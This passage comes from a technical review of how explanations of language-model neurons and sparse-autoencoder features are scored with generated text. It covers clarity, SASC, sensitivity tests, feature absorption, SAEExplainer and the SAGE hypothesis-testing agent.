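The absolute value gives credit to a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the concept appears. Dictionary features are inactive on most text, so ties are common and it matters how they are counted. The formula in *FADE* counts only outright wins, so taken literally, it gives a feature that is inactive on every text W = 0 and a perfect clarity of 1. Counting each tie as half a win gives a clarity of 0, which makes more sense.

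Suppose a feature fires on lighthouses. A writer produces five sentences from the explanation "lighthouses" and five from "the sea". Five neutral sentences have activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and σ is 2.

| | "Lighthouses" | "The sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on matching texts | 6, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean difference (D) | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of pairs won (W) | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 0.76 | 0.04 |
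| Higher mean than neutral texts | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest activation | 6 | 10 |

For "lighthouses", four sentences beat all five neutral ones, which makes 20 wins. The silent sentence ties with four neutral ones and loses to the fifth. Each tie counts as half a win, so the total is 22 out of 25, or 0.88. Only one of the sentences about the sea mentioned a lighthouse, and Clarity gives "the sea" almost no credit for it. Researchers have also used two other tests. Both explanations pass if only the means are compared, and "the sea" ranks first if only the strongest text counts.

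If a feature is inactive on every neutral text and fires on a share s of the matching texts, W is s + (1 − s)/2, so clarity, 2W − 1, equals s. For a dictionary feature, clarity is therefore close to its sensitivity on text written from the explanation. This doesn't hold for most neurons, because their activations are rarely exactly zero and a matching text can score higher than a neutral one by a tiny margin.

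### Counterexamples and candidate explanations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. To score each explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some existing corpus passages, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Later papers call this simulation scoring. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

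The explanations tended to be too broad, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to write possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and used the results to revise each explanation. For a neuron with the explanation "days of the week", GPT-4 might suggest a sentence about Thursday. If the neuron doesn't fire on it, the explanation needs narrowing. OpenAI reports that these revisions raised scores, but warns that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation.

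Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, used generated text for the score itself. Their method, called SASC (Summarize and Score), can explain anything that turns text into a number, including models of brain regions, which later led to experiments with stories written for people in brain scanners. It works as follows:

1. Run three-word phrases from a corpus through the feature and find the 50 with the highest activations.
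2. Show GPT-3 a random 30 of these and have it suggest five explanations.
3. For each explanation, have GPT-3 write ten sentences related to it and ten unrelated ones.
4. Keep the explanation with the largest mean difference, D.

To check whether this picks out correct explanations, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial features with known answers. Each had a key phrase, such as "related to math". They used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and the feature's activation rose as a text's numbers got closer to those of the key phrase. They then judged by hand whether SASC had found essentially the right explanation, and compared it with a version that skipped the scoring step:

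| Condition | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from text relevant to the feature | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added when choosing phrases | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped in every condition. It helped most with noise, probably because the noise affected only the choice of phrases, so scoring could still reject the bad explanations that resulted. Explanations with a higher D were also more often correct. A method that used gradients to construct strongly activating input found only 9% of the answers.

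These artificial features are probably easier to explain than real ones. Their activation rises gradually as a text gets closer in meaning to the key phrase, so a sentence on roughly the right topic gets some credit. With a dictionary feature that fires on one particular word, a sentence without that word gets none.

Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's explanations with ones that people had written for dictionary features in BERT. SASC's explanation had the higher D 61% of the time, and the average D was 1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for people. But SASC chooses the best of five candidates by D, and the human explanations weren't selected this way, so the comparison favors SASC. It also doesn't show that a reader would find SASC's explanations more accurate.

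### All the matching texts and no others

Huang and colleagues used generated text to audit the explanations of GPT-2 neurons. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where a neuron fired on text that didn't fit its explanation, they searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit.

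If the writer lists different cases before writing, an explanation is less likely to pass only because the writer repeated an easy case. A writer asked for sentences about days of the week might mention Wednesday every time, and the explanation would then pass even if the neuron fires only on Wednesday. Huang and colleagues found a neuron with this explanation that fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday". Another neuron, supposedly for color words, fired in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta".

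On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fit its explanation, and only 50% of the texts it fired on matched that explanation. The harmonic mean of these two figures, the F1 score, is 0.56. Explanations taken from randomly chosen neurons scored zero, so the neurons' own explanations contained useful information, but they were far from accurate.

Some of the errors may arise because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas the explanations mainly describe what activates a neuron most strongly. Some of the texts that didn't fit an explanation may therefore have activated the neuron only weakly.

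The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, so ranking the best-scoring explanations by simulation score didn't help find the most accurate ones. The two measures may still be related in general, because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

Huang and colleagues describe how an explanation can score well on corpus text and badly on generated text. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten corpus passages, five with the strongest activations, which all contain "2000", and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random ones have a 0.5% chance of including it, so the explanation will almost always get a high score. A writer who covers both years evenly will mention "2001" in half the sentences,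 which will make the error obvious.

### Passing with one lucky sentence

Corpus scores nevertheless became more common as they got cheaper. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that its method would interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, describe generating activating examples as an earlier approach. None of their five scores tests text written from an explanation.

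Their surprisal score comes closest. It measures how much more probable a corpus passage is to a language model when the prompt contains the explanation instead of the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages. In effect, the score measures whether the model might have written the real activating passages from the explanation, so it avoids the problem of a writer who repeats one easy case. But the scores correlated at only 0.34 with people's ratings of explanations, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing, so surprisal isn't yet a good substitute for either kind of test.

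In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) returned to using generated text to score explanations. They credit Huang and colleagues and EleutherAI for the idea behind this "input score". For each explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The explanation passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five.

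One study compared explanations based on top-activating corpus examples with ones based on the tokens a feature promotes in the model's output. Explanations from corpus examples passed for about 57% of dictionary features in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Giving the explaining model both kinds of information raised this to 67%. For neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, explanations from corpus examples alone passed 86% of the time.

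The higher rate for neurons doesn't mean they are easier to explain. A neuron has some activation on nearly any text, so one group of sentences will almost always have a higher mean than the other, and a worthless explanation will pass about half the time. A dictionary feature may not activate on any of the ten sentences, in which case both means are zero and the explanation fails. The input score is therefore useful for comparing explanations of the same features, but not for comparing neurons with dictionary features.

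A vague explanation can also pass the input score by luck. Suppose the writer has a 10% chance of including the trigger in each sentence, and none of the neutral sentences activate the feature. One sentence with the trigger is enough to pass, and the chance of getting at least one is 41% with five sentences and 88% with 20. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer explanations have a similar advantage, because they give the writer more chances to include an activating token. Clarity largely avoids this problem because it depends on how many of the sentences activate the feature. In this example it would average 0.1, and more sentences would make it steadier.

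Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used generated text to look for triggers that a corpus search had missed. They took 1,850 dictionary features with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and wrote explanations from the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences that Gemini wrote from the explanations and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens. Of the 1,850 features, 576 fired on at least one prompt.

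That is good evidence that many apparently dead features work, but weaker evidence about writing from explanations. Only 70 of the features fired on one of Gemini's sentences, while 423 fired on a prompt containing just the start-of-text marker and one token. Such short prompts are unlike ordinary writing, so a researcher would still need to test the same token in normal sentences.

### Where generated text and corpus text disagree

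Puri and colleagues calculate clarity alongside two scores based on corpus text, responsiveness and purity. They have GPT-4o mini rate at least 500 passages on whether they express the concept in the explanation. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, but compares passages that express the concept with those that don't. Purity is high if the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the concept.

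The clarity prompt calls for texts that vary in style, tone, context, length and structure. This should reduce the repetition of easy cases, but the texts may still miss parts of the explanation. The neutral texts come from a corpus, because a writer told to avoid a topic may write unnaturally or mention it anyway. Singh and colleagues had suggested the same precaution.

The researchers tested about 1,000 features of each type from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using their own explanations based on corpus examples. The average scores were:

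| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Dictionary of about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Dictionary of about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The smaller dictionary did better than the neurons on both corpus scores but worse on clarity. Part of the difference may come from how the formula treats activations of zero, since tiny differences in activation can raise a neuron's score, while a dictionary feature that stays at zero has no such differences. But Puri and colleagues also found a group of dictionary features with low clarity and fairly high corpus scores. Their explanations were close to the right concept but too imprecise to guide the writing of text that activates the feature, such as "belt" for the expression "under someone's belt". The larger dictionary probably has lower clarity because it divides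 concepts more finely, which makes precise explanations harder to write.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that scores based on generated text penalize explanations that are too broad but can reward ones that are slightly too narrow, and that corpus scores do the reverse.

Suppose a feature fires only on watermelon, but its explanation is "sweet fruit". If one in ten sentences about sweet fruit mentions watermelon, clarity is about 0.1. But in a detection test with 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, a judge using the explanation gets nearly every passage right, because all the activating passages mention sweet fruit and hardly any of the random ones do.

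Suppose the feature fires on any sweet fruit, but its explanation is "watermelon". Every sentence the writer produces activates the feature, so clarity is close to 1, however varied the sentences are. If only 10 of the 100 activating corpus passages mention watermelon, the judge recognizes those 10 and correctly rejects the 100 random passages, for an accuracy of 55%.

A researcher who has both the detection and clarity scores can tell which way to revise an explanation. High detection with low clarity suggests that the explanation is too broad, while low detection with high clarity suggests that it is too narrow. Averaging the scores would hide this difference. The audit by Huang and colleagues also checks for both problems, because it combines generated sentences with corpus text on which the neuron fires.

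Features chosen for a high corpus score don't reliably have explanations that do well on other measures. Puri and colleagues looked at neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose explanations came from a system tuned for simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

### Training an explainer on activations

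*SAEExplainer* uses generated text to train a model that writes explanations. The explainer receives a dictionary feature's direction as an addition to its own hidden state, so it can describe a feature without seeing any corpus examples. The training works like this:

1. Teach the explainer to reproduce existing Neuronpedia explanations for 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the model and layer.
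2. For each of several thousand other features, have it write six candidate explanations.
3. Have another language model write four texts from each candidate, and score the candidate by the strongest activation among them.
4. Train the explainer to favor the best candidate over a lower-scoring one, usually one that scored at least 15% less, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved explainer.

The lower-scoring candidate is usually the best of those that fall short by this margin, so it is often a plausible but less effective explanation. The training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the higher-scoring explanation relative to the other.

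The main test of the results is generative accuracy. A model writes ten sentences from an explanation, and the score is the share that exceed half the highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia. This is stricter than the input score, because every sentence counts and a weak activation isn't enough. The comparison covered 300 new features from each layer, with explanations from several other models:

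| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |

The explainer learned from GPT-4o mini's explanations but scored far higher than they did, so the activation feedback taught it something new. Its lead over the stronger models is partly due to the choice of test, which used different prompts from the training but also rewarded explanations that produce strongly activating text. On the input score for the Gemma 9B layer, SAEExplainer and GPT-5 were almost tied, at 77.3% and 77.0%.

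The reward also encourages narrow explanations. One Llama feature's first explanation, "references to naval ships and their specifications", had a generative accuracy of zero. After one round of feedback, the explanation covered shipbuilding and naval history, particularly the classes and fates of ships, and scored 0.8. After a second round, it covered building and commissioning ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and scored 1.0. The last version is the best guide for writing text that activates the feature. But the feature may fire just as strongly on American or French ships, and sentences about the Royal Navy can't show whether it does.

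An experiment that raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten points to the same problem. The change increased generative accuracy but lowered the output score, which measures how well an explanation matches the text a model writes when researchers steer it with the feature. The paper interprets this as a sign that selecting for the strongest activation narrows the explanations, so they miss some of the feature's broader meaning. Adding a corpus score to the reward might prevent this by penalizing explanations that cover only part of what activates the feature.

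Another of the paper's examples shows why such explanations need follow-up tests. GPT-5 had explained a Llama feature as verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with several such verbs didn't activate it. SAEExplainer's explanation was film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such invented titles reached an activation of 12.44, more than four times the highest on Neuronpedia. The new explanation is much better, but the sentence doesn't show whether activation requires a film title, the word "Hates", or both. A researcher could test this with "She hates Mondays" in ordinary prose and with a film title that has "Loves" in place of "Hates".

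The low recorded maximum also makes generative accuracy easier to achieve. For this feature, a sentence counts as a success with an activation of about 1.5, an eighth of what the generated sentence reached. A larger corpus search would probably raise the threshold, and explanations that seem equally good now might then get different scores.

The neutral texts in these tests are usually too easy to reveal much about an explanation's specificity. For the Gemma 9B layer, the average activation on neutral texts was between 0.47 and 0.70 for all five sources of explanations, including one not in the table. On matching texts, it ranged from 18 to 29, so nearly all the difference in scores came from those texts. Near misses, such as sentences about merchant ships for the naval feature, would be a harder test.

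### Finding the cause of a failure

When sentences written from an explanation don't activate a feature, the cause may be the writer, the explanation or the feature itself. The score is the same in each case, so a researcher needs other evidence to identify the cause.

One way to check the writer is to read its sentences. Huang and colleagues found that more than 95% of theirs were valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens and has no direct access to the letters in them. They used a program to check explanations that involved spelling, and removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences before calculating the scores. Another check is to change the writer. When Singh and colleagues used the much smaller LLaMA-2 13B instead of GPT-3 to write the test sentences, the share of correct answers on artificial features fell only from 88% to 85%. The choice of writer mattered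 little for those simple topics, but it may matter more for features that respond to code or unusual grammar.

Sometimes the writer follows the explanation, but the explanation is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations contain the phrase "related to", which leaves the writer to decide how far the concept extends. If two competent writers produce very different sentences from the same explanation, that explanation probably needs rewording.

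Boggust and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity with a structured language for explanations. It has separate notations for an exact string, the forms of a word, and a category of meaning, so a writer can tell whether "color" means the word itself, variants such as "coloring", or colors such as red and blue. Across three dictionaries, these explanations scored about as well on clarity as ones in ordinary language, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the two standard methods. Precise notation makes a failure easier to interpret because the writer has less room to misunderstand the explanation, though the explanation can still be wrong.

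The feature itself may have no trigger that a short explanation can describe. Corpus scores can also help identify the problem. If the activating passages fit the explanation but the generated sentences don't activate the feature, the explanation is probably too broad or leaves out a detail. If the passages don't fit the explanation, it may be wrong, or the feature may respond to several unrelated things. A researcher can then try new explanations, or have an AI agent repeatedly write, test and revise them, but repeated failures don't prove that no good explanation exists. The researcher can also skip the explanation and have the writer imitate the activating passages.

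## Imitating corpus examples without an explanation: feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues have a language model imitate passages that activate a feature, without giving it an explanation of the feature. They measure the feature's sensitivity as the share of imitations that also activate it. Because the method uses no explanation, a bad one can't be the reason the feature doesn't activate on an imitation.

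### Why drop the explanation

Earlier tests of sensitivity started from a named concept. In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson described one in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short corpus passages and rate how relevant a concept was to each, from 0 to 10. They then counted how often the feature for that concept fired on passages rated 9 or higher. They preferred filtering a corpus to generating text because filtering only requires the model to recognize the concept. A model generating text would have to cover all the ways the concept appears, in the right proportions, and might have blind spots that are hard to predict.

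They tested three features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They could not test a fourth, for the Golden Gate Bridge, because the passages contained too little about it. All three tested features failed to fire on most of the matching passages. The tourist feature, for example, did not fire on a passage about flying over Angkor Wat.

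These failures are hard to interpret because the features may be unreliable, or the name "brain sciences" may be too broad for its feature. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that several features divide a broad topic among them. One feature fired very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not fire.

The result of such a test can depend entirely on the description, as it did for the naval feature in *SAEExplainer*. Tian and colleagues want a test that works as if they had a perfect explanation, precise enough to produce convincing new examples but no broader. In their preliminary experiments, giving the writer an automatically generated description along with the examples made its texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general. The same problem may have limited GPT-4o's performance in ContextBench, where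 the prompt also contained a description and examples.

### From corpus snippets to new texts

The test has four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of corpus text through the model in passages of 128 tokens, and record where the feature fires.
2. Cut out 15 snippets, each with an activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Ten snippets are the strongest available, and the other five come from a random draw that favors stronger activations.
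3. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten similar texts.
4. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires, however weakly.

One feature in the paper fires on the word "resource" in code and technical questions. One snippet is a question about the Java equivalent of a JavaScript resource folder, and the writer produced a question about configuring the resource directory in a Python web application. If the feature fired on eight of ten texts the writer produced, its sensitivity would be 0.8.

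The prompt tells the writer to vary its texts only in the ways the snippets vary. This keeps the test fair, but any gaps in the corpus carry over to the texts. If all the snippets for ContextBench's celebrity feature were about recent celebrities, the new texts would be too, and a perfect score wouldn't show that the feature also fires on famous people from the past. Most of the snippets are also among those that activate the feature most strongly, so the score doesn't measure how reliable its weaker activations are.

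The test covers only features that pass two filters. A feature must have at least 15 snippets in the 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. It must also fire on at least 90% of its own snippets after the researchers shorten them, because if it doesn't fire on the snippets themselves, its failure to fire on imitations is uninformative. Many features don't pass this second filter, presumably because they depend on words more than ten tokens back.

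The main study sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed both filters. The results therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, and other features may be less reliable. Across 112 SAEs from a separate collection, the second filter raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983. Some of that increase comes from removing unfair tests, and some may come from removing features that really are unreliable, so neither figure is a good estimate for a whole dictionary.

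### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

Most of the 2,061 features had high sensitivity, but some fell at every level. Tian and colleagues compared these results with interpretability scores from a standard test similar to detection. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Eight of those 23 never fired on a generated text.

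With only ten texts per feature, some low scores could be due to chance. But if every feature fired on 86% of suitable texts, which is about the average for dictionaries of this size, chance would put only about ten of the 1,347 features at 0.5 or below. This estimate assumes that the ten texts fail independently. The writer might make the same mistake in all of them, so it is also important to check the texts themselves.

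Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24. A weak correlation makes sense because the interpretability test rarely includes passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. "Sweet fruit" did well on detection for the same reason. Generated imitations can include such passages because the researchers choose them without knowing whether the feature will fire.

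Conversely, some features had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. The researchers looked at these features, found that most seemed easy to interpret, and attributed the low scores to noise in the automated interpretability scoring.

### Checking the generated texts

A low score is evidence against a feature only if the texts really resemble its snippets. To check, Tian and colleagues ran a blinded test with 102 texts, using features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Raters saw several of a feature's snippets beside one new text, and judged whether the text was indistinguishable from them, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. They did not know which kind of text they were rating:

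| Kind of text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, which stayed silent | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Another real snippet that activates the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The silent texts looked almost as good as real examples. The sample is small, so the true gap between the first two groups could plausibly be as large as 20 percentage points. But even if a fifth of the silent texts were flawed, the scores would not change much. If a feature fired on five of ten texts, about one of the five failures would be flawed, and leaving it out would raise the feature's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.56.

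Human raters can still miss something that all the snippets share. If the "resource" feature fired only in sentences with a particular kind of punctuation, a rater might not notice when a text lacked it. The feature would then reliably detect something narrower than people had assumed, but it would still miss some mentions of "resource", which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to find them all.

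The researchers also found a flaw in about 30% of the texts. These have five or fewer tokens before the one that should activate the feature, whereas the snippets were cut to include ten. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than the others. The shorter context may explain three of the eight features that never fired.

Copying would cause the opposite error. If the writer repeated the snippets word for word, even an unreliable feature would fire. The researchers therefore measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end at the activating token:

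| Texts compared | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real snippets | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| A generated text and a snippet | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

The writer borrowed short phrases slightly more often than real snippets share them with each other, but it rarely copied longer ones. The generated texts were somewhat more alike than the snippets, so ten of them probably vary a little less than ten real snippets.

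### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Researchers often train wider dictionaries, which contain more features, hoping to capture finer distinctions. Tian and colleagues compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The share of texts that failed to activate a feature was therefore about twice as high for the wider SAEs.

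Wider dictionaries may contain more rare features, but the decline remained when the researchers reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of common and rare ones. The decline also held with other cutoffs in the second filter. The standard cutoff excluded 51% of features in the narrowest dictionary and 79% in the widest. If many of the excluded features are unreliable, the decline across whole dictionaries could be steeper than the averages suggest.

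The decline also appeared in seven types of SAE with up to 65,000 features, though it may be slight at these sizes. After filtering, the Gemma SAEs in this collection averaged 0.984 with 4,000 features and about 0.981 with 65,000. These averages mix SAEs with different numbers of active features and are well above the Gemma Scope figures for the same width, so the two sets may not be comparable.

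At a given width, SAEs with more features active on each token tended to have higher sensitivity. A later study found the opposite. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. To separate the effects of width and k, they trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The averages for rare features, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were:

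| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

SAE width made almost no difference to sensitivity, while raising k lowered it considerably. The researchers attribute this to the cutoff between the features the SAE keeps and those it discards. Rare features often score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

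The type of SAE doesn't easily explain the conflict, because Tian and colleagues' collection included TopK SAEs and showed the same general upward trend. One possible reason is that Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states across each text before measuring activations, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. Their dictionaries were also much narrower than the Gemma Scope ones. When they kept k at 64 on Gemma 2 9B and increased the width from about 16,000 to 65,000, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 to 0.647. Width may therefore matter more in large dictionaries, but the effect of the number of active features is unsettled.

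Paraphrases are also a harder test for a feature that responds to one particular word, because the feature should not activate when a paraphrase replaces that word. Tian and colleagues give their writer 15 snippets with the activating tokens marked, so it is more likely to keep the words that activate the feature.

### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that looks like a good detector of words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short". A separate feature for variants of "short" fires instead.

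The researchers checked that this second feature also carries spelling information. Its direction contains a small component of the direction for "starts with S". When they set the feature's activation to zero, the model became much less able to identify the first letter. When they first removed only that component, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Training encourages absorption because it rewards the SAE for using few features at once. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both. If it builds "starts with S" into the "short" feature, it can reconstruct the hidden state equally well by activating only that feature.

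Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When the researchers changed the data so that the second concept appeared only alongside the first, the feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

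Absorption fits part of the pattern that Tian and colleagues found. In spelling tests, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which is also where Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity. The average absorption rate reached about 0.35, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

But absorption probably isn't the whole explanation. Bussmann et al., in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced it by training nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones learn general concepts and the larger ones add specific ones. The sensitivity of these SAEs still fell as they got wider. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind used a version of this training for its newer SAEs. These may have less absorption than the SAEs Tian and colleagues tested, but their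 sensitivity may still fall with width.

A researcher could test whether absorption explains a particular failure by checking which other features fire on the texts that don't activate the target feature. If the "short" feature fires wherever the "starts with S" feature is missing, and the "short" direction contains part of the "starts with S" direction, absorption is the likely cause. If no related feature fires, the SAE may have failed to capture the concept in that text.

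Ten imitations can miss a small amount of absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a hypothetical feature that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Ten random tokens starting with S would have a 40% chance of including at least one failure. The chance may be lower for imitations, because the writer may reuse words from the snippets, which contain only words on which the feature fires. If a researcher suspects that the feature fails on specific words, it is better to test those words directly.

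A sensitivity score also doesn't measure specificity, so a feature that fired on every token would get a perfect score of 1. This matters when comparing SAEs, because Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in SAEs with more active features caught more of the right words but also fired on more of the wrong ones. The SAEs with more active features in which Tian and colleagues measured higher sensitivity may likewise have features that fire more often on the wrong text. Checking this requires near misses, which are texts that resemble a feature's activating examples but shouldn't activate it.

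## An agent that writes, tests and revises: SAGE

When sentences written from an explanation don't activate a feature, a researcher can use the failure to improve the explanation. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 do this in a single pass by suggesting counterexamples. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that repeats the cycle. The agent is a language model that runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next.

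### How the loop works

SAGE gives a language model several roles:

1. An explainer reads ten top-activating corpus examples from Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses about the feature. At least one has to be a negative control, a claim about what should not activate it.
2. A designer writes a text that should activate the feature if a particular hypothesis is right.
3. SAGE runs the text through the model that contains the feature and records the activation.
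4. An analyzer compares the activation with the prediction and gives the hypothesis one of four verdicts. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the analyzer has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or SAGE reaches a limit on rounds.
5. A reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence and can ask for a few more tests. It then writes the final explanation from the accepted hypotheses.

| Verdict | Result of the test | What happens next |
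|---|---|---|
| Accept | Strong activation, as predicted | The hypothesis goes to the reviewer |
| Reject | Repeated texts fail to activate the feature | SAGE drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | The prediction is partly right | SAGE rewords the hypothesis and tests it again |
| Refute | The activation contradicts the prediction | SAGE keeps the hypothesis and tries a different text |

Despite its name, a "refute" verdict leads to a retest of the hypothesis, which makes sense because the fault may lie in the text. If the hypothesis is "mentions of watermelon" and the designer's sentence mentions only "a slice of melon", testing a second sentence is fairer than rejecting the hypothesis.

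SAGE can accept more than one hypothesis, which helps with features that have unrelated triggers. For example, one feature in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fires on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". SAGE listed "amnesty" and the group of three words as separate triggers.

### "Can't" and code locks

The tests can add information that top examples don't provide, as another Qwen3-4B feature shows. Neuronpedia's explanation was that this feature detects English negative contractions with "n't". Top examples that contain "can't" fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the feature detected only "can't".

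In SAGE's tests, the feature fired on the "'t" after "can" in "can't", and changes in spelling, punctuation and line breaks made little difference. It didn't fire on the second test text, which contained "won't", or on the tenth, which contained "don't". SAGE's final explanation was that the feature detects the ending of "can't", with moderate activations that occasionally extend to other tokens.

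The second example is a Gemma 2 2B feature for locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The feature fired on code for locks in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door" or on ordinary uses of "unlock" and "Sherlock".

This result is less of a correction, because Neuronpedia's explanation already described the feature as being about multithreading, the kind of programming that uses these locks. The door sentence is also ordinary prose rather than code, and it uses another meaning of "lock". Testing a sentence like "The thread waits until the lock is free" would help show whether the feature activates only on code or also on prose that uses the word in its programming sense.

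### Results on 120 features

Han and colleagues used GPT-5 in every role. They tested ten random features from each of four layers (3, 7, 11 and 23) in three models. The Qwen features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. For comparison, GPT-5 wrote one-pass explanations with Neuronpedia's method, using the same source of corpus examples.

They scored the explanations in two ways. Generative accuracy is the score that *SAEExplainer* later adopted, here with a pass mark of half the highest activation among the ten corpus examples. Predictive accuracy measures how well an explanation predicts activations on other corpus passages, much like OpenAI's simulation score. The averages across the four layers were:

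| Model | Generative, one-pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose most at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.68. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.23, while predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65.

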